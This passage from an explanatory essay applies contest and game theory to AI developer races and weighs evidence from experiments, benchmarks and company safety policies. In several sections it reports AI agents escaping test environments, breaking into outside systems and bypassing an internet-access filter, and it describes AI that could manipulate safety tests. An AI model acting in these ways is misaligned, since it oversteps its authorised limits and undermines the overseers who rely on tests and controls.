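| 10 sales | $19,100 | $15,000 | Both |
| 20 sales | $15,000 | $9,200 | Each about half the time |
| 40 sales | $4,400 | $1,700 | Neither |

Cheating is most tempting in a close contest, where 10 extra sales are most likely to change the winner. Evenly matched managers both cheat, so their advantages cancel and each is $12,000 worse off than if both had been honest.

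When one manager has a head start of 20 sales, neither can settle on a choice. If the favourite is honest, the underdog would cheat, because cheating is worth $15,000, more than the trick costs. The favourite would then cheat too, because cancelling the underdog's advantage is also worth $15,000. But once the favourite cheats, cheating is worth only $9,200 to the underdog, less than it costs. The underdog would stop, and the favourite would then have no reason to continue. Each therefore cheats at random, about half the time.

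If the trick costs $10,000 on average instead, the favourite cheats 86 per cent of the time and the underdog 14 per cent. The underdog expects the favourite to cheat, so its own cheating is barely worth the risk. The leader may therefore cut more corners than the laggard in a moderately uneven contest, even though the leader gains less from cheating against an honest rival.

For an AI developer, the answer depends on the kind of corner being cut. Skipping a month of testing saves a month, a fairly predictable benefit, so it resembles the forbidden sales trick and should tempt close rivals most. Releasing a system that nobody knows how to control is closer to a losing team taking off its goalkeeper, a gamble that should tempt laggards most.

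### A laggard that gambles with everyone's safety

The sales managers harm only themselves, but a state that deploys a dangerous technology may also harm its rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader in capability, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race can be more dangerous than an uneven one.

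A simple example shows the same pattern. Suppose cutting corners triples a developer's odds of winning but carries some risk of a disaster that destroys everything for everyone, whoever is ahead. As before, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 minus enmity, and disaster is worth 0.

Suppose a laggard has an enmity of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of winning if it is careful. Its expected payoff is then 0.19, from a 10 per cent chance of 1 and a 90 per cent chance of 0.1. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning to 25 per cent, and its expected payoff to 0.325 if no disaster happens. It will therefore accept a risk of disaster of up to 42 per cent, which would reduce the 0.325 to 0.19. The table gives this limit for developers in different positions when the rival is careful.

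| Chance of winning if careful | If it cuts corners | Highest risk accepted, enmity 0.9 | Enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 96% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% | 29% | 14% |
| 25% | 50% | 41% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| 1% | 3% | 14% | 2% |

The leader accepts the least risk because it already expects to win and would be risking its own victory. At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard with a one-in-ten chance of winning accepts much more risk than an equal, so it becomes more careful as it catches up. At an enmity of 0.5, the same laggard accepts slightly less risk than an equal because it minds losing less. A developer with a one-in-a-hundred chance accepts less risk than an equal at either level of enmity, because cutting corners would risk a disaster and still leave it almost certain to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly mention that a state that learns it is far behind may cede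 the prize and so lower the risk.

A close race is not always safer than an uneven one, even at high enmity. Suppose a shortcut carries a 35 per cent risk of disaster each time a developer takes it. A laggard with a one-in-ten chance of winning would take it and the leader would not, so the risk of disaster is 35 per cent. Two equal developers would be safer only if each trusted the other not to take it, in which case neither would. If one took it, the other would do better to take it too than to accept a 25 per cent chance of winning, and the risk of disaster would then be 58 per cent.

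In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a close race is the most dangerous at any level of enmity, because a leader gives up safety little by little to stay just ahead of its rival. In the illustration, a developer can only take the shortcut or not, so a leader cannot respond to a slightly closer rival by being slightly less careful. Which is more realistic depends on whether real safety decisions are matters of degree, like how long to test a system, or yes-or-no choices, like whether to deploy it.

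In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a technology safer may also prompt states to take more chances if they are holding back from the riskiest technologies. Economists call this risk compensation. Suppose neither state will deploy a system with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, but one would deploy it at 10 per cent. Research that halves the system's risk then raises the risk to the world from zero to 10 per cent. Stafford and co-authors conclude that risk compensation weakens the benefit of such improvements and may reverse it.

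### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each company chose between Safe development, which moved it one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds.

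The company that had gone further at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split it. Each round also paid a few points, and Unsafe paid more than Safe whatever the rival did. But a winner that had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A loser faced no risk of a setback and kept its round payments.

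The next table shows a company's expected points in a nine-round race.

| How the companies play | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival that is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival that is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

If both companies always chose Safe, they would do well at the higher levels of risk, but either could then take almost the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once. A lead of half a step was enough to win outright, as a tiny lead in capability is in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

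Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported neither of the two main ones. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the rate was about 56 per cent in both groups. They also expected people's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task to predict their choices, but it did not. The 10 per cent group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups.

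The finding in the title comes from an unplanned analysis of 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. When both participants in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step of lead over the rival lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 26 per cent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A participant who was equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe when level would choose Unsafe about 43 per cent of the time when one step ahead and 57 per cent when one step behind.

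That estimate adjusts for whether the participant chose Unsafe in the first round. Without the adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113) and no longer statistically significant. The pre-registered type of model gives −0.286 (p = 0.064). The estimates are similar in size, but the evidence that they differ from zero is weak.

The effect also depends on what the companies have just done. The next table shows the sum of the fullest model's coefficients for each situation.

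| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
| --- | --- |
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Participant chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Participant chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Only the first row has its own significance test, but the positive figures mean that among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. In a simpler model that does not separate these situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though not significantly. Falling behind may have led participants to choose Unsafe after a safe round, but the data do not show that it did so throughout the race.

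Bias could also make the effect of trailing look smaller than it is. Participants who often chose Unsafe moved faster and so tended to be ahead, which makes leaders look more reckless than being ahead made them. Adjusting for the first-round choice is an attempt to correct for this, and it strengthens the estimated effect of trailing. Fernández Domingos and Han say that the coefficients should not be read as causal.

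The rival's last choice predicted whether a participant would choose Unsafe better than the gap between the companies did, so participants seem to have copied their rivals more reliably than they took risks to catch up. After a round in which the participant had chosen Safe and the companies were about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 83 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen it. This effect was statistically significant in every version of the main analysis but fell just short of significance in the pre-registered type of model.

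Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of how strategies spread in a population, which roughly reproduces how often people chose Unsafe at each level of risk. Companies in the model either always make the same choice or copy their rival's last move, regardless of the gap between them. The model therefore supports the idea that unsafe choices spread by imitation, but it provides little evidence about how companies respond to falling behind.

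Every pair started level, and any gap came from the participants' own choices. A test of whether an unequal start makes a race safer would have to give one side a head start, as Silipo did in his patent race. The risk in this experiment also fell only on the participant who took it, and the prize was worth £2.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Fernández Domingos, Han and a larger team had AI systems play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) used large language models, AI systems that read and write text, as the rival companies. The team first repeated the main analysis of the human data and got almost the same coefficient for the gap, −0.295. This confirms the original calculation but adds no new evidence about people.

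A separate analysis measured how much each piece of information about the race helped predict whether a person would choose Unsafe. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the total and the gap for 14 per cent.

The seven main models tested differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose it 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did so 17 per cent of the time, and the three Google models did so between 73 and 83 per cent of the time. Individual models also behaved more uniformly than people. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

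Pham and colleagues looked more closely at race position in races with three to five companies, all run by the same model. In some races, the prompt also described the executive in charge on a six-point scale from cautious to risk-seeking. The table gives the percentage of GPT-5-nano's choices that were Unsafe.

| Executive described in the prompt | Leading or tied for the lead | In between | Last |
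| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no description or a cautious executive, the model took more risk when it was behind, as the human study's title suggests. With a moderate or risk-seeking executive, it took more risk when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably comes from the bias that complicates the human data, since a company that often chooses Unsafe tends to end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano, a related model, behaved almost the same whether it was ahead, level or behind. Without a description, it chose Unsafe 84 to 87 per cent of the time in each position.

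The models' instructions affected their play far more than their position did. Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested with all six descriptions. By contrast, people's willingness to take risks, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear whether the models could keep track of who was ahead. When Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time. In another test, showing a model the consequences of each choice raised its Unsafe play from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game was the same.

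The table also doesn't distinguish leaders from equals, because Pham and colleagues count a company tied for first as leading. Every company is therefore a leader in the first round. They suggest comparing companies with the same history of choices, or randomising those choices, to find out whether position itself changes behaviour.

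## Do AI developers meet the conditions of these models?

People in the laboratory race could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, and the prize was £2. AI developers can only estimate their position, and nobody knows what winning would be worth. The models link racing to poor safety only if the rivals are nearly level, a small lead is worth a lot and working faster means taking fewer precautions. AI developers may not meet all of these conditions.

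### How even is the race?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, held the top score, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

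These figures make the race look closer than it was, because they count models rather than companies. The longest lead after GPT-4 was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1, but o1 replaced another OpenAI model that had led for 96 days, so the company led for more than six months. Epoch also counts any rise in the score, however small, as a change of leader.

The table gives the best score of some leading developers in Epoch's data to June 2026.

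| Developer | Best model | Released | Score | Points behind the top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 8.6 |

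OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively level. Epoch's margin of error for each of their models spans more than 11 points. In June, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, but after Epoch recalculated the index, Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind.

Alibaba's best model scored about the same as a Google model from six months earlier. So two companies were in a very close race, with several more trailing by a few months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every developer knows the others' capability, only the gap between the top two affects the leader's safety.

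In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, while Epoch's index ranked GPT-6 Astra first. Both rankings cover models that outsiders can test. Companies may have stronger systems that only their own staff can use, so the true gap between them could be larger or smaller than the public one.

It is also unclear whether seven weeks is a short lead. Armstrong and colleagues measure a lead by how much safety the runner-up would have to give up to close it. If full precautions would delay a model by 26 weeks, a seven-week lead is 0.27 on their scale, and at an enmity of 0.8 the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.34. If full precautions took less than about nine weeks, the same leader could take all of them and still finish first. Benchmarks measure the gap between models, but nobody has a comparable measure of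 how long adequate precautions take.

### Does the winner take all?

Close races are most dangerous when a tiny lead wins the whole prize. The market for AI has not worked that way so far. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and another report, from August, had put OpenAI's at only a little over $40 billion, so the exact split is uncertain. But both companies were clearly earning tens of billions of dollars a year.

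A divided market can still be a contest. If the two bus companies shared the airport route in proportion to their lobbying, each would have the same reason to spend as in a lottery for the whole licence. The incentive to compete depends on how much a small lead changes the shares.

Leading Epoch's index does not seem to change developers' revenues much. Anthropic lost first place in September 2024 and did not regain it until June 2026 at the earliest, yet by then its revenue was comparable to OpenAI's. Customers may care about things that a general index misses, such as price, reliability or skill at one kind of work. If AI development is no more decisive than this, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives little reason to fear a close race.

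But present revenue is a poor guide to the future prize. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, plans for AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, and warns that very fast progress in AI and some other fields could upset the global balance of power. A developer that expects to reach such a system first might race for it even if today's market rewards a narrow lead only slightly.

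Enmity may also differ between pairs of rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is close to what the models mean by high enmity. But the Chinese developers in the table were about half a year behind. The closest rivals were two American companies, which may mind losing to each other much less. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the longer lead over China would offset some of the greater enmity.

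### Does speed come at the expense of safety?

OpenAI's year in front allows a rare comparison between a wide gap and a narrow one. In April 2025 the technology news site The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This is what the theory predicts, because OpenAI's lead had also shrunk.

This evidence covers one company over two years, and other things changed in that time. OpenAI's testing now includes automated procedures alongside in-depth reviews, so a shorter review is not necessarily weaker. OpenAI also finished reviewing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it could not have known that the model would lead for a year.

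Staff moves give some idea of where safety work gets its resources. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They came from the part of the company that serves customers, so the move need not slow capability research. It does not show how Anthropic divides its computing power, which is the split that matters in Gan's model.

Anthropic made a more direct trade in November 2026. The company delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carried a CNN report. It used the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). It also set up new computing systems to protect its models from theft. This fits the assumption that capability and safety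 compete for the same people and time, although here safety gained.

Competition might also reward safety work. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release better models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to elicit deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A second model scores the result, so developers can improve alignment much as they improve a benchmark score. Over 2025, misalignment scores fell sharply at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress. Rinehart treats xAI as an exception.

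If he is right, some precautions speed a developer up, or at least help it win customers. Companies would take these profitable precautions however close their rivals were. Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which each unit of safety means one less unit of progress, would then describe only the remaining precautions. Competition would still discourage those, such as a long delay to rule out an unlikely catastrophe.

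Rinehart grants that misalignment may not keep falling as models become more capable. Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, in which case a good audit score would mean less. Rinehart's article appeared in April 2026, before models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments that summer and some hacked into real systems (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Better audit scores in 2025 did not prevent these incidents, although they might have been worse without the audits.

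Amodei describes another way competition can help, which he calls the race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He sees a tension in his own position, because a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices but also speeds up the whole field.

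### What the companies promise about rivals

Anthropic once promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the old policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Similarly, in Polborn's model, a developer gains no safety by being stricter than its most reckless rival.

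In the version in force from July 2026, Anthropic commits to delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' equilibrium, in which the leader is as careful as its lead allows.

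The commitment may rarely apply. "Highly capable" roughly means AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Since new models have led Epoch's index for a median of seven weeks, Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no rival was close behind.

If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic separately commits to match or exceed those measures, and to delay if it has to. This commitment does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the dangerous case in the contest models. In that case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it does not promise to. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

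In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi sums up the change as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else has done so first. He also argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes future coordination between companies and with governments harder. In any truce between rivals, a company has less reason to hold back if it expects the other to revise its promise when keeping it becomes difficult.

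OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival does, not on who is ahead. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

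How much the third condition restrains OpenAI depends on the kind of risk. If the risk depends only on the most reckless system, as in Polborn's model, copying a rival's looser safeguards adds no danger, so the condition is easy to meet. If each system has its own hidden flaws, a second loosely guarded system adds danger, and the condition should stop OpenAI from releasing one. In either case, the fourth condition would keep OpenAI somewhat stricter than its rival, unlike the developers in Polborn's model.

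In 2026 OpenAI called the framework that contains this clause the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The wording may change, since *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company planned to revise its rules. Both companies' clauses are evidence that developers think their precautions should depend on their rivals. They are weak evidence of what the companies do, because a company can loosen its precautions without a clause, or have one and not use it.

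### The pauses of 2026

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two evenly matched developers take no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost evenly matched in mid-2026, and both then held back.

In July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to the same Axios report. It halted training more widely in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI then shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to *OpenAI shelves new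 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

Anthropic's delay in November differed in that Amodei described it as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic put off training its next model. It also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, fell short of its standard, and it limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

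Six weeks is nearly as long as the median time a model has led Epoch's index, so a company with a typical lead could lose almost all of it. The setback to Anthropic is harder to judge. It had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its strongest ones, and a later start to training delays only the next generation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors apparently did not expect six weeks to lose Anthropic the race, although a share price can move for many reasons in a day.

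The pauses are evidence against the simplest race model, but a more elaborate one could explain them in several ways. Decisiveness may be low enough for evenly matched rivals to stay careful. Some of the precautions may also have been in the companies' own interest, since a model that ignores its limits is hard to sell and a company whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits. Politics may have contributed too. Anthropic announced its delay, and Amodei called for new laws, less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters turned against AI.

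The companies may also have been trying to slow each other down. Johnson writes that Amodei did not intend to stand alone while competitors passed Anthropic, and meant the pause to nudge other companies towards a larger halt. Developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot slow their rivals, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can, and there a tie can have the opposite effect to the one it has in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

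Safety knowledge in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* advances at a steady fraction of racing speed, and disaster can strike only while the most capable system is ahead of it. Two level firms can race, which makes profits grow quickly but exposes both to disaster, or they can advance only as fast as safety does. If the yearly risk is constant whenever they are ahead of safety, moving slowly together is worth more to both of them when

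yearly risk of disaster > (1 − safety speed) × growth rate of profits in a race

where safety speed is a fraction of racing speed. Suppose profits would grow by 30 per cent a year in a race and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Slowing down then costs 15 percentage points of growth, and it is worth it if racing carries a risk of more than about 15 per cent a year. The firms in this calculation care only about their own lost profits. If they also minded the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower risk.

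Each firm is still tempted to pull ahead while the other holds back. In equilibrium, both firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so what a firm does depends on what it expects its rival to do.

In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind always races. The leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up, so its caution helps keep the race close. When the firms are level, both pause, unless they are so far ahead of safety that waiting for it would take too long, in which case they race.

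Two nearly level companies that both hold back look more like this equilibrium than like Armstrong and colleagues' race. But this is weak evidence that rivalry contributed to their restraint. Models from both companies had broken into outside systems earlier in the year, which would have given even a company with no rivals a reason to stop.

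## Would keeping AI rivals unequal make them safer?

Contest designers usually make contestants more equal because they want more effort. A government that feared a close AI race might instead keep the rivals unequal. It could lengthen the leader's head start, limit what each developer spends, make computing power cheaper for one of them, or reduce what the winner gains. Some of these measures help or do harm depending on the size of the gap between the rivals.

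### Can a lead buy safety?

The best-known case for a wide gap concerns the United States and China. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that if the two countries were evenly matched, both would keep advancing AI for its economic and military value. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. A country can get ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time to be careful, or by holding its rival back. Amodei preferred to hold China back with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips, though he said this might be futile.

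Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company he runs, makes a similar argument. It says that tighter controls and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) might lock in a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from the controls.

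By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader that is six months ahead can take every precaution and still win if full precautions take six months and each side thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine. If China were the only rival, American companies could already spend six months on precautions and still win.

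But the two leading American companies are nearly level, and export controls do nothing to separate them. Amodei answers that one law can bind all the Western companies, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. Opponents of such laws say that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down, and he thinks they are right. In his view, a lead over China would let the United States adopt a safety law without being overtaken. The lead does not improve safety until somebody passes the law.

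### Would the leader spend it?

A leader might treat a small lead as a reason to hurry. Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Rodriguez also explains, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, that no company wants to slow down first because holding back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers. Favourites in laboratory contests did not reliably ease off either.

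A lead may also be hard to keep. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

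The same leakage could let leaders take precautions while giving up less of their lead. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies tested new models for an extra six months before releasing them, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each month of precautions shortens the leader's lead by a month. If the delay also held the laggard back by half a month, a six-month lead would cover a year of precautions. However, delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, where some of the danger lies.

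The United States also has far more computing power than China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the advantage at about nine to one, while Rodriguez puts it at about sixteen to one. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. If capability grows with the logarithm of computing power, a country with nine times its rival's supply could give up half of it and keep more than two-thirds of its capability advantage. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong. China might pool its computing power when American companies cannot, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

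A lasting lead brings a different danger. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line, so one country could win for good only by permanently disabling the other, through conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation. A country that saw this coming might strike first. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* describes Amodei's aim as living under all-powerful American-owned AI instead of all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Amodei argues that democracies would use the power better.

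Trying to hold a rival back could also make it more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so if export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. A hostile laggard may also take gambles that a leader would refuse.

When a failure by any developer could harm everyone, being ahead does not protect the leader from harm caused by a rival's system. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that Chinese developers often release models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A longer American lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it would make Chinese models safer only if it also gave the United States more influence over Chinese practice, which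 Anthropic expects it would.

### Capping effort

In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale showed that a cap on effort can increase total effort when the contestants are unequal, even though a cap seems the most direct way to slow a race. In AI development, a government could impose such a cap by limiting how much computing power a developer uses to train one model.

In the all-pay auction described earlier, the airport licence is worth 150 to the favourite and 50 to the underdog. Like the cap of 24, a cap of 20, with ties settled by a coin toss, stops the favourite from outbidding the underdog, so both bid the maximum. Their bids total 40, compared with an average of 33.3 without a cap. The favourite's bid falls from an average of 25 to 20, but the underdog's rises from an average of 8.3 to 20.

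| Highest bid allowed | Total, values of 150 and 50 | Total, values of 100 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 33.3 | 100 |
| 40 | 33.3 | 80 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |

For the unequal pair, any cap between about 16.7 and 25 raises the total. A higher cap does not change the expected total, and a lower one reduces it. For equal companies, a cap never raises the total, and a cap of 20 cuts it by 60 per cent.

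A cap therefore suits an even race, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, better than a lopsided one. Che and Gale say that limits on each firm's research spending could raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner. The extra effort would come from the laggard, which may have less to spare. If the laggard had 40 units of computing power, the cap of 20 would lead it to put half of them into capability, up from about a fifth on average.

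A tight cap can also bring in new rivals. Suppose a third company values the licence at 45. Without a cap it stays out, because any bid would cost more than its chance of winning is worth. Under a cap of 14, it can bid 14 for a one-in-three chance worth 15, so all three bid the maximum and the total is 42. With only the first two companies, the same cap would have lowered the total to 28.

These increases depend on the coin toss. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine suppose that the politician prefers one side's policy, and in their model tightening a binding cap always lowers total spending. Their result may be the closer guide for AI, since two developers at the same cap would probably not have even odds either. One would have better ideas or data. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* adds that a government setting a cap in advance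 should always expect a lower cap to reduce total spending, even though spending may rise in a particular contest.

The effect of a cap also depends on how it is enforced. Che and Gale, replying in 2006 to critics of *Caps on Political Lobbying*, agreed that a cap backed only by fines does not change the total contestants pay. But part of that total goes to fines instead of bids, so even a cap of this kind on AI developers would reduce their capability effort.

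They also considered contestants who switch to something the cap does not cover. A lobbyist might replace donations with time, and an AI developer might replace computing power with more researchers or better algorithms. If the stronger side relies more on the capped resource, the cap hampers it more, which narrows the gap and raises the two sides' total cost.

### Subsidising one side

A government could instead change what each developer pays for computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, which harms all of them.

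Much depends on θ (theta), which measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. When θ is 1, doubling performance halves a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster unless it does more safety work. When θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety.

Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and θ measures how steeply the need for safety work rises with performance. A developer has odds of four to one of avoiding a disaster, and cheaper chips lead it to double both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, its odds fall to about 2.8 to one, because the need for safety work grows faster than the work itself. If θ is 0.5, they improve to about 4.8 to one. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, raising the price of computing power for everyone makes the race safer only if θ is above a threshold, which is 1 in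 this example. A tax on computing power would therefore make such a race safer if safety is harder to scale than performance, and more dangerous if it is easier.

A subsidy for one developer can reduce the risk of disaster more than any common price. If the subsidy is large enough, the rivals can't compete, the recipient has plenty left for safety, and the probability of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 per cent. But unless θ is low, a small subsidy increases the risk, because it makes the recipient more powerful without freeing it from competition.

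This result assumes that performance is useful only for winning. A company that also earns more from a better system, or wants it sooner, would keep spending on capability after its rivals dropped out. AI companies sell their systems, so they fit the assumption poorly. A subsidy of that size would also amount to choosing who builds the most powerful AI, and would concentrate power as much as a national lead would.

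With a smaller subsidy, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues consider a subsidy that halves the price of computing power and two developers, one of which gets twice the performance from the same amount.

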